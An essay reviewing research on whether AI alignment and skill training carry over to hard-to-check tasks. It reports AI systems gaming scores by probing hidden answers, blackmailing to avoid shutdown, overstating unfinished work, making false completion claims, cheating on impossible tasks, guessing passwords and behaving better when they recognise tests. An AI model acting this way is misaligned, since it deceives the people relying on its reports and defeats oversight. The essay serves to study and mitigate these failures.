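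Human difficulty is also more relevant to AI developers, who train on whatever people can check, whether or not a model finds it easy. Kordi and colleagues' findings are still a good reason not to assume that transfer across a small difficulty gap will continue across a large one.

### Checkable rewards and open-ended work

Open-ended work differs from mathematics and code in form as well as difficulty. The difference in form gives some reason for concern, because *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* reports almost zero or negative transfer when researchers presented the same procedure in a different form.

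Many people in AI nevertheless expect broad transfer. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in a 2026 interview that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will improve models at other work too. Models already write well, for example, although no program can verify good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train on human feedback. The quality of the writing may therefore owe little to training on mathematics and code.

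To separate the two explanations, researchers could give one copy of a model extra training on mathematics and code alone, leave another copy unchanged, and have experts grade open-ended work from both without knowing which copy produced it. If the trained copy earned higher grades, the gain would come from the training on checkable tasks.

Two studies from the fall of 2026 test whether skill carries over between tasks that a computer can score. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents chose training data to raise language models' scores on one set of benchmarks, and researchers measured the effect on other benchmarks. Scores on these rose by 4.3 points in medicine and 3.2 in coding but fell in mathematics. The study covered 45 cases, across five subjects and nine combinations of agent and model. In 24 of them, performance fell below its level in the round with the largest gain on the first set.

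*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) had a more encouraging result. Its agents went through repeated rounds of improvement, and researchers then tested them on four benchmarks that weren't used to select the improved versions. Some of the largest gains came in weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks, so skill can evidently carry over between very different subjects. But anyone can compute a score for a weather forecast, so this doesn't show that the gains would extend to work without such a score.

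### AI agents that optimize the performance gap recovered

Because PGR is a single number, AI agents can work to raise it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents try to do so. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the models' task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

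The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. They could therefore recover hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Some agents did this for the five test questions they were least sure of. Others trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Limiting submissions suppressed these tricks only when the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

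In mathematics and coding, the agents also found shortcuts that avoided the problem. They noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often right, and they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues had kept a second test set with different questions to catch methods that worked only on familiar data, but some of the shortcuts worked on that set too because both sets shared the same patterns.

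The 0.97 is therefore weaker evidence than a score on a test used only once. Wen and colleagues ran a fairer test by applying two of the agents' methods, found on the chat data, to mathematics and coding. The best one improved on the human-tuned methods in both, while the other worked in mathematics but failed in coding. They also tried one of the agents' best methods, which had reached 0.78 in the small experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It gained half a point, which could easily be noise. They suspect they had not adapted it well enough, but so far the large gains have appeared only in small models.

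### From levels 1 and 2 to level 3

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws on this kind of experiment in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He argues that when people cannot judge an AI's output, they can still study the process that produced it, including how the AI's behavior generalizes. For example, if physicists can check problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that a model trained on problems people can check will also do well at level 3.

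How strong the evidence is depends on what else could explain the success.

| What the model has learned | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trick that works only on easy problems | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| To give answers that people will judge correct | Right | Right | Wrong wherever people misjudge |
| To give correct answers | Right | Right | Right |

Testing at level 2 can rule out the first row but cannot separate the other two. People's judgments are reliable at that level, so a model that gives correct answers and a model that gives answers people approve of will both pass. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds between them by P(pass | correct answers) / P(pass | approved answers), which is 1 however many level 2 problems are used.

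Researchers can partly get around this by introducing errors on purpose. If the labels at level 2 come from a supervisor who is sometimes wrong, a model that has learned to give answers the supervisor approves will repeat the errors, and researchers can detect this by checking its answers against the hidden ones. Weak-to-strong experiments do this, and their models fell between the two rows. But the method depends on how closely the introduced errors resemble human ones, and a small model's mistakes may differ from those of a physicist at level 3.

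The step from level 2 to level 3 may also be larger than the one before it. Researchers could measure how quickly transfer declines across several checkable levels, but they would still have to extrapolate to level 3. Carlsmith points to scheming as a further problem. A model with a hidden objective might do well at levels 1 and 2 in order to be trusted at level 3.

The argument works better as a warning than as reassurance. If a training method fails to carry over from level 1 to level 2, developers have little reason to rely on it at level 3, but success does not rule out the main danger.

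### Two stand-ins for uncheckable tasks

Level 2 problems are harder than level 1 problems, but people can still check them. Bowkis and colleagues propose two stand-ins that are meant to be closer to hard-to-oversee tasks.

The first consists of tasks that experts can judge and other people cannot. Researchers could train a model on laypeople's judgments, or on an easier proxy task, and have experts score the result. The laypeople's mistakes would be real human mistakes, unlike a small model's. *Sandwiching* experiments use the same gap between laypeople and experts to test forms of AI assistance. But because experts supply the answers, the experiment cannot reveal errors that the experts share.

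The second consists of research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. The answer can come from a later discovery, which may contradict what every expert believed when the data ended. In principle, researchers could train a model only on texts from before 1887, ask it whether light needs an aether, and score its answer against what physicists learned later. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older models to compare training proxies, because more research has been completed since those models' data ended. But older models are weaker, so the results might not hold for current ones.

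Finished research is also a selective sample, made up of questions that somebody managed to settle, often because a decisive experiment was possible. For the hardest questions about AI safety, such an experiment may be unsafe, and a model could do well on the settled questions without doing well on these.

### Why honest conduct may transfer differently

Comparing a model's answers with hidden correct answers can show whether it is right, but not whether it describes its work honestly. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 hard questions correctly. One marks most of its 30 wrong answers as doubtful, while the other presents all 100 with equal confidence. They have the same accuracy and so the same PGR, but only the first helps users tell which answers to check.

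Skill and honesty may also respond differently to training on easy tasks. If Hase and colleagues are right, easy examples mostly draw out knowledge the model already has, and much of that knowledge is useful on hard problems too. But a model can learn to report its work accurately all the time, or only when someone could catch a false report. Both habits earn the same reward on tasks people can check, and they lead to different reports only on tasks nobody can check. If the model has learned the second habit, greater skill might make matters worse, because a more capable model can write a more convincing account of work it did not do.

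Honesty could also transfer better than skill. Even when a model can't solve a problem, it can report that it skipped a test or that it is guessing. Experiments on skill cannot settle which of these effects is stronger. That requires experiments that measure conduct. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes experiments of this kind, in which AI agents tried to reduce deception, flattery and other failures instead of raising accuracy.

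## Does a behavioral fix carry over? Controlled experiments

Researchers first saw behavior spread from one kind of task to others when they trained models to behave badly. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models trained in one narrow kind of misbehavior, such as writing insecure code, then did other harmful things, such as giving dangerous advice, deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

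More recently, Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small model on simulated office work in which breaking a stated rule earned more reward. On an unrelated data-analysis test, one of the trained model's submissions used the answers it was supposed to predict as inputs. Its error was practically zero, but its predictions failed once Shen hid the answers. Before this training, the model had left the answers out of its inputs.

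Good conduct may spread the way bad conduct does. To find out, researchers apply a behavioral fix and measure its effect both on tasks like those used in training and on different tasks. The effect on the training-like tasks is an effect on S. The effect on the different tasks can stand in for the effect on T, but how well depends on which tasks the researchers choose.

### Training on cases that resemble the test

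In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's behavior mostly to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, and the good conduct Claude learned there did not carry over to the scenario, where it used tools such as email on its own.

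To study possible fixes, the researchers used three scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. The most obvious remedy was to train it on similar cases, so the researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of them and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. Training on these transcripts only reduced the rate to 15%.

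The researchers then changed the transcripts so that the model gave ethical reasons for resisting the temptation instead of simply ignoring it. To do this, they instructed the model to think carefully about rules, openness and human authority while it generated the transcripts, then removed the instruction before training. Training on these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%, or about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

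Although training on cases like the test nearly eliminated misbehavior in the three scenarios, it did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such a fix risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

Another set of training data worked better. It consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice, so the model has no temptation to resist and no tools to use. Training on 3 million *tokens* (word fragments) of these conversations also reduced the misbehavior rate in the three scenarios to about 1%, while training on cases like the test took 85 million tokens to reach that rate. The model trained on the advice conversations also did best overall in the audits.

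The fix depended on how the answers were written as well as on the topic of the conversations. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, almost as high as with no fix. A developer who copied the idea but wrote weaker answers could easily conclude that the idea doesn't work.

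Released models also provide some evidence. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations very different from those cases, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

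Kutasov and colleagues report a result about blackmail and similar acts. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating. A model might give up blackmail and similar acts while still gaming its tests.

### What giving reasons adds

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested whether giving reasons helps a trained behavior carry over, using a deliberately trivial behavior. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math solutions that put the final answer in a box, then asked it for things like gift advice. It boxed only 10.3% of these answers. When each training solution began with a statement that the model always puts its final answer in a box, the rate rose to 94.5%.

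The improvement seems to support the idea that a stated reason turns a habit into a general policy, but much of it may come from something other than the content of the reason, at least for a behavior this simple. A sentence that had nothing to do with boxes, noting that the question was one of a larger set, raised the rate to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this.

Including reasons in training answers can also help bad behavior carry over to new scenarios. In another experiment, they trained versions of a model to argue against being shut down. The version whose training answers gave the most explicit reasons for staying in operation argued most strongly against shutdown in new scenarios.

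### Training on documents about AI

Developers can also change a model's expectations about how AI systems behave. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. The documents did not mention the blackmail scenario, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) had a less encouraging result. The researchers took a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing to behave well, and another on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing to behave badly. A third copy was trained on neither set. They then gave all three the same further training in mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

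The effect of the documents faded as the tests became less similar to them. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on documents about good AIs first and the one trained on documents about bad AIs last. In chat tests, the two copies trained on documents usually scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly in tests with tools, which included impossible coding tasks and Apollo Research's tests for covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose.

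The two companies' experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Anthropic's documents described the character the model itself was meant to have, while OpenAI's described various fictional AIs. The later training also differed. The benefit of Kutasov and colleagues' documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training was itself aimed at preventing harm. OpenAI's copies then trained on mathematics and code, where nothing directly rewarded good conduct.

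Documents may also work better when combined with examples of good conduct. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) trained a model on 41 million tokens of documents explaining its rules, then on examples of following them. On tests unlike the examples, this model misbehaved less than one trained on the examples alone, whether there were 1,250 examples or 80,000.

Later training can also undo a fix. De la Fuente and Conmy took a model that its developers had trained to adopt a philosophy of impermanence, partly to make it less inclined to protect itself. Further training on harmless, unrelated material could erase this effect while leaving the model's abilities intact. A test of a fix can therefore go out of date if the developer keeps training the model, just as a validated surrogate can when treatments change.

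### A penalty for breaking rules

Shen's fix is closer to what a developer might do about cheating. The model worked on jobs that it could do locally or by sending requests to an outside service, and its instructions limited the number of requests. Nothing physically stopped it from exceeding the limit, and exceeding it got more work done. One version trained on the amount of work alone. For another version, Shen subtracted a penalty if the model had broken a rule at any point:

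reward = work reward − λ × (1 if the model broke a rule, otherwise 0)

Following the rules earns the most reward if λ is larger than the extra reward from breaking them. For example, if the best rule-abiding attempt earns 0.70 and the best rule-breaking one earns 0.95, any λ above 0.25 is enough. Shen used λ = 1, which would reduce the rule-breaking reward in this example to −0.05.

The results below are for new tasks of the same kind. A violation counts as profitable if it earned more than was possible within the rules.

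| | Original model | Trained on work alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Attempts with a profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work done under the limit (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with a higher limit (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

In the last row, the instructions allowed more requests. The model trained with the penalty used them and did nearly as much work as the version with no penalty, so the penalty did not simply teach it to do less.

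Shen then tried both versions on a different kind of task. The model had to prepare a product for release and get it approved, but the owner changed the validation rules after the product had passed. The model then needed a new report before it could publish, even though the product was still fine. The version trained on work alone finished without a violation in 53.1% of attempts, and the version trained with the penalty did so in 89.1%. In a variant where the approval message itself created new obligations, the rates fell to 27.1% and 62.5%.

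In a separate experiment, Shen reversed the direction of transfer, training models on tasks about reporting test results honestly and evaluating them on tasks about sharing limited resources. The version without the penalty committed profitable violations in 45.2% of attempts, compared with 27.4% for the version with it.

These comparisons can overstate the penalty's effect. Training on work alone taught the control model to break rules, so the penalty is compared with a model that training made worse rather than with a neutral baseline. The comparison is still the right one for a developer who will train on task rewards anyway and must decide whether to add a penalty.

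### Rewarding good conduct in one field

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tried to produce good conduct more broadly. They wrote realistic conversations in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering, and rewarded the model for traits such as truthfulness, caution about risks and openness to correction. The conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data. They trained a control model on standard data alone, with the same amount of computing power.

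On new conversations that tested the same traits, the average score was 0.607 with the fix and 0.406 without it. The researchers also ran 53 tests that other teams had built or that OpenAI already used for other purposes. The model with the fix did better on 44 of them and scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

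The conversations alone did not produce these gains. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked.

In their strictest experiment, all the added conversations were about health. The model still did better than the control on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 points higher. On impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400 and the control scored 0.136, though it still cheated a great deal. Health conversations have almost nothing in common with coding, so the model must have learned something more general than how to talk to patients.

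### Ten fixes found by AI agents

The experiments by Chen and colleagues are the closest thing so far to a series of comparable trials. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misconduct, one at a time, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each kind, they tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers measured each improvement as the share of the possible gain:

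share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on two benchmarks and ignoring a third.

For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Each kind of misconduct had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw, and the leading fix improved the score on all ten. If the fixes had done nothing and each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten improving would have been about one in a thousand. Most of the fixes also reduced misconduct in open-ended audits, in which another model invented new scenarios over several turns of conversation.

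Transfer depended on how many benchmarks the agents optimized. The improvement did not transfer when they optimized only one. This fits the result of Kutasov and colleagues, whose narrow fix also relied on a single kind of case.

The fixes may have had side effects. The models' scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and mathematics scores fell 10 points after the fix for reward hacking. The tests were large enough to detect a collapse in ability, but too small to distinguish declines of this size from chance.

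The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version's alignment score in the audits reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing the audit score itself, so a separate test would be needed to show how far the improvement extends.

### Paired effects

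The table below gives the effects of the main fixes. Where it gives two figures, the first is for the comparison model and the second for the model with the fix.

| Fix | Effect on tasks like those in training | Effect on different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting temptation in cases like the test (Kutasov and colleagues) | Misbehavior: 22% to 15%, or to about 3% with reasons | No reduction in separate audits |
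| Ethical advice to users (Kutasov and colleagues) | No figure | Misbehavior in tempting scenarios: 22% to about 1% |
| Constitution and stories (Kutasov and colleagues) | Better knowledge of the constitution | Blackmail: 65% to 19% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs (OpenAI) | Better answers to similar questions | No significant difference in tests with tools |
| Penalty on resource tasks (Shen) | Profitable violations: 70.8% to 0% | Release tasks finished without a violation: 53.1% to 89.1% |
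| Penalty on reporting tasks (Shen) | No violations in 48 attempts | Profitable violations on resource tasks: 45.2% to 27.4% |
| Good conduct in twelve fields (Jagadeesh and colleagues) | Trait score: 0.406 to 0.607 | Average gain of 9.1 points on 53 tests |
| Good conduct in health (Jagadeesh and colleagues) | No figure | Average gain of 11.3 points on 19 tests |
| Reducing deception (Chen and colleagues) | 85% of the gap closed | Better on a held-out benchmark and in audits |

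Cancer researchers could calculate a trial-level R-squared from their ten colorectal trials because those trials all measured progression and death in patients with the same disease. We shouldn't treat each row here as a trial and do the same, because the rows involve different kinds of misconduct, in models ranging from 2 billion parameters to the size of Claude Sonnet 4. Most rows also lack a number in one of the two columns.

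Even the complete rows are hard to compare, because the share of an effect that carries over depends on the scale used. Shen's penalty on resource tasks had an effect of 70.8 percentage points on those tasks and 36.0 on the release tasks, so about half carried over. The ratio is similar for good conduct in twelve fields (20.1 and 9.1). Measured as a share of the possible improvement, as in the study by Chen and colleagues, the effect of Shen's penalty was 100% on the resource tasks and 77% on the release tasks, so about three-quarters carried over.

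Pooling such different fixes could also create a relationship that does not exist within any one kind of fix, as in Schultzberg's example with two kinds of change.

Someone could calculate a more meaningful R-squared from the records of Chen and colleagues. Their agents tried 1,601 methods, or about 160 for each kind of misconduct, mostly on the same model and with the same tests. The researchers report that audit results improve as benchmark scores rise. But the methods were often very similar. For flattery, 98% of them trained the model on its own answers with the flattery removed. As with the centers in the eye trial, a high R-squared among such methods would be weak evidence about a fix that works differently.

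Jagadeesh and colleagues give another reason for caution. They compared the scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests and found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between tests. A model that ranks high on one test is barely more likely to rank high on another. But these correlations are based on whole models, which differ in many ways, so the effects of a particular kind of fix could still be more strongly related across tests. Some pairs of scores were much more strongly correlated, such as the score for the traits they trained and a test of factual accuracy, at 0.85.

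The table also cannot show how often fixes fail to carry over, since researchers may be more likely to publish fixes that worked. Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies Claude's inner workings. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment with no failure rate, but the team has investigated many of Claude's failures and has probably seen fixes that never appeared in a paper.

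### Models that recognize tests

All these measurements could be misleading if models behave better when they recognize a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it thinks a situation is real and never when it recognizes a test. Before a fix, it recognizes 10% of tests, so its measured rate of misbehavior is 0.9 × 20% = 18%. If the fix only teaches it to recognize 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.1 × 20% = 2%, while the rate in real use stays at 20%.

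A held-out test does not solve this problem, because the model may recognize it as a test too. If a fix makes the model better at recognizing tests in general, scores on trained and held-out tests will rise together. The errors in the two estimated effects are then correlated, as in the colorectal cancer trials, and the fix appears to transfer better than it does.

Something like this may have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda says the model seemed to be 0% misaligned in Anthropic's tests, but had simply recognized when it was being tested. Anthropic had trained this model on cases like the blackmail test, which may have made it less prone to blackmail, better at spotting such scenarios, or both. A blackmail rate near zero is consistent with all three possibilities.

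Kutasov and colleagues ruled out one form of the problem, because the models they used had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario and so could not have read about it. The models could still have noticed that the situation was contrived. The researchers suspect that Claude took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story. Claude also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. A change of name should not affect how an honest agent behaves, so the effect of the safety training may depend partly on the name.

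OpenAI says test recognition may explain its results. Documents about AIs facing moral choices might teach a model what alignment tests look like, whether the AIs in them choose well or badly. That would help explain why documents about bad AIs sometimes improved scores as much as documents about good ones. The researchers' main suggestion, though, is that both kinds of document made alignment a more prominent idea for the model, which helped it learn good conduct later. They did not run an experiment to distinguish between these two explanations.

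Researchers can reduce the problem in several ways. One of OpenAI's chat tests continues real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, because they give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any fix that made a model more aware of being tested. But that requires measuring awareness, usually by reading the model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. A model that can do that might also recognize a test without mentioning it.

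Audits can also miss serious problems for other reasons. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had found no sign of misalignment that severe.

### Which of the different tasks were hard to check

Most of the held-out tasks in these studies differed from the training tasks but were not hard to check. Anyone who reads the transcript can tell whether a model blackmailed an engineer. A program records every rule violation in Shen's tasks, and cheating on impossible coding tasks is also easy to count. To test whether models conceal uncertainty, Chen and colleagues used science questions with known answers.

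Misconduct is easy to detect in these tests partly because researchers set up the opportunity for it. In the scenario about sabotaging research, they know in advance what sabotage would look like, but nobody has a list of the flaws a model should report in a real safety experiment.

The health tests used by Jagadeesh and colleagues come closer to a hard-to-oversee task. Some grade answers against criteria written by physicians, and a patient could not reliably grade those answers. In one experiment, the model improved on health tests even though the researchers left health and science out of the added conversations. Grading against physicians' criteria resembles the stand-in with expert graders that Bowkis and colleagues propose, and both methods can miss mistakes that the experts share.

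The direction of transfer matters too. The fixes that carried over most widely started from open-ended conversations, about ethical dilemmas or health, and improved conduct on tests that are easy to score. Developers who correct cheating on coding tests hope for transfer in the other direction, from easily scored tasks to open-ended ones. Shen's penalty did start from tasks that a program can check, but every test of whether it carried over also used such tasks.

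Chen and colleagues come closest to testing transfer in the direction developers need, because their agents worked on benchmarks and the audits were open-ended. But a language model judged the audits, checking for misconduct that the researchers had already described. The researchers warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. None of these studies trained a model to stop cheating on coding tasks and then had experts grade its judgments of research without knowing which version of the model had produced them.

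## What users and testers see on hard tasks

Much of the evidence about hard-to-check work comes from people who use AI models for it. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, published a detailed account of his experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He often gave the models tasks that were hard to check or close to the limit of what they could do. He also let them run for long periods without supervision, with one AI agent planning the work and others carrying it out.

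### Unfinished and overstated work

In one project, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, in which one operation can start before another has finished. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. Greenblatt had to ask directly before the model acknowledged that it had not done the conversion.

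In another case, several AI runs tried different methods to raise a score, and Greenblatt had a model describe and merge the methods. One method got its high score by blatant cheating. The merging model did not clearly flag this, although it confirmed the cheating immediately when asked. By then, Greenblatt had spent time tuning the combined method.

Greenblatt tried to stop the models from quitting early by giving them a checklist. Before finishing, a model had to output a sentence saying it had completed the whole list. Models sometimes output the sentence when it was false, or blamed time limits that did not exist. Greenblatt writes that he has not seen Claude models lie in a clear and obviously intentional way, but the false checklist statements come close.

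Models tended to skip the harder parts of a task, where they were more likely to fail and a program could not easily check the result. Cheating was most common on very hard tasks that lacked clean automatic grading and offered a shortcut close to something legitimate. For example, someone building a software exploit may reasonably simulate one part while working on another, but models sometimes presented mostly simulated results as a complete success. On some kinds of tasks like these, Greenblatt saw cheating in well over half of attempts. He expects far less cheating in ordinary programming when the user follows the work closely.

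### Apparent-success-seeking and flawed grading

Greenblatt calls this pattern *apparent-success-seeking*, a tendency to make work look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. He attributes it mainly to training, which rewards it because graders of hard-to-check tasks make mistakes. He doesn't think it is deliberate sabotage.

Suppose a project has ten parts and a model can do only eight of them well. If it attempts all ten, the grader sees two failures and gives it 0.8. If it skips the two it can't do well and writes a confident summary, a grader who doesn't notice gives it 1.0. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to skip the hard parts without saying so.

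Anthropic found a related fault while training Mythos 5.1. Some computer-use tasks opened on a login screen but supplied no password, so the model earned more reward by guessing one. Anthropic audited these training environments and found that about half either rewarded hacking or left an accessible way to do it. On new computer tasks, the model used similar hacks about 15% of the time. These findings are not direct evidence that flawed rewards caused the overstated reports Greenblatt saw in earlier models. Some of those reports may have come from a lack of skill, since a model can't warn anyone about a bad experiment if it doesn't recognize the problem.

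His account is like a set of medical case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to particular patients. Case reports can reveal a danger. In 1961, doctors in Australia and Germany linked the drug thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborns, which were otherwise very rare. But when an outcome is common without the drug, as in CAST, doctors need a control group.

Greenblatt's examples show that a model can seem to have made much more progress than it has, and they suggest where to look for the problem. But they can't isolate its cause or the effect of any one fix. He saw more brazen cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but the comparison is uncertain because his work shifted toward tasks where models are more likely to cheat at about the time Opus 4.6 came out. Opus 4.6 also left fewer tasks badly incomplete, which he attributes mostly to its ability to handle five times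 as much text at once.

### Why the developer's assessments look better

Anthropic assessed its models much more favorably. In April 2026, it called Claude Mythos Preview "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin", in a passage Greenblatt quotes. According to the technology site All Things How, Anthropic described Opus 4.7, released the same month, as "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior".

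Anthropic later published figures from training. On tasks that several models shared, the final report contradicted the model's actions in 0.59% of attempts by Opus 4.6 and 0.18% by Mythos 5.1. Greenblatt's account and these figures can both be accurate, for several reasons.

The first is what counts as a false report. Anthropic's classifier flags only clear contradictions, whereas many of Greenblatt's examples involve omissions or misleading emphasis. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims of completion in Anthropic's audit, but it scored close to other recent models on most other measures of misleading users, including important omissions and failure to disclose bad or lazy work.

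The tasks also differed. Anthropic lists very long runs, work by several agents and impossible tasks among the blind spots of its audit. Greenblatt's projects often involved very long runs by several agents on tasks at the edge of the models' ability.

As models improve, a fixed set of tests becomes easier for them, and fewer of the tests are near the limit of their ability. Suppose models cheat on 2% of tasks well within their ability and 40% of tasks near their limit. If half the tests are near the old model's limit, its measured cheating rate is 21%. If only a tenth are near the new model's limit, its rate is 5.8%, even though it cheats just as often as the old model on tasks that are equally hard for it.

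Greenblatt also suspects that Anthropic has tuned its models to its own tests and its employees' typical work, and that commercial incentives may make its reports too favorable. The report on Mythos 5.1 is some evidence against the second suspicion, because in it Anthropic says the model did slightly worse overall than Opus 5 in the audit and was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

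How often a model appears to cheat can depend more on the measure than on the model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of training attempts in one large family of coding tasks. On tasks shared with other recent models, it tried to obtain answers or hidden tests from outside the task materials in roughly 20% of attempts. Anthropic cautions that whether such an attempt is bad often depends on the context.

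### Cheating on impossible tasks

Cheating is easier to count on tasks with no honest solution. The table below shows how often Claude models tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks, using Anthropic's results as summarized in *Reward Hacking* and by All Things How.

| Model | No instruction about cheating | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
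| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

All six rates are multiples of 2.5%, so each may come from as few as 40 attempts. If so, the differences in the first column could easily be chance, but the effect of the instruction on Opus 4.7 is too large to be. The newer models seem better at obeying a ban on cheating, but they are not clearly less likely to cheat without one.

An instruction does not always reduce cheating. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer, Opus 4.6 cheated in 24.0% of attempts without the instruction and 31.6% with it. Mythos Preview cheated in 13.3% of attempts without it and 3.8% with it.

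According to Bowkis and colleagues, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. This figure can't be compared directly with the 45% for Opus 4.7, because a model can cheat and admit it, or claim success without trying to cheat.

More recently, Anthropic gave its models computer tasks behind a login screen without supplying a password. Every model, including Mythos 5.1, tried to guess or find a way in on every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious hacks about 20% of the time. These tasks are too different from the coding ones to show a trend, but the newer model did not just report that it was stuck.

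Impossible tasks are easy to check, so they are only an indirect guide to research that nobody can check. But like that research, they make the model choose between admitting failure and appearing to succeed.

### Scoring the same task twice

One software developer noticed the problem while improving a spam filter. The filter was a language model whose instructions included a few labeled messages as examples. The developer asked an AI assistant to add new, more varied examples, but the assistant copied in test messages that the filter was getting wrong. The filter's test score then rose only because its instructions contained some of the answers.

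The developer proposed scoring such tasks twice, once with a measure that the model can game and once with a more robust one:

apparent-success gap = gameable score − robust score

For the spam filter, the gameable score could be accuracy on the original test, and the robust score could be accuracy on new messages. Suppose both start at 75%. Copying test messages might raise the gameable score to 95% and the robust score to 76%, a gap of 19 points. Good new examples might raise them to 85% and 84%, a gap of 1 point. Anyone who looked only at the original test would prefer the copied messages.

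In a small trial, the developer gave four models this request 20 times each. After each reply, the developer sent a second message complaining that some examples were identical to test messages and asking for new ones.

| Model | Runs that copied test messages | Runs that disclosed the copying | Runs that copied again after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
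| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Qwen3-coder | 15 of 20 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

The trial covers a single task. A model that copied no test messages in 20 runs could still copy them up to about 14% of the time. Sonnet 5's examples closely followed the pattern of the test messages without repeating them. The developer counted copied messages but did not run the filter on new ones, so the trial shows that copying occurs but does not measure the gap.

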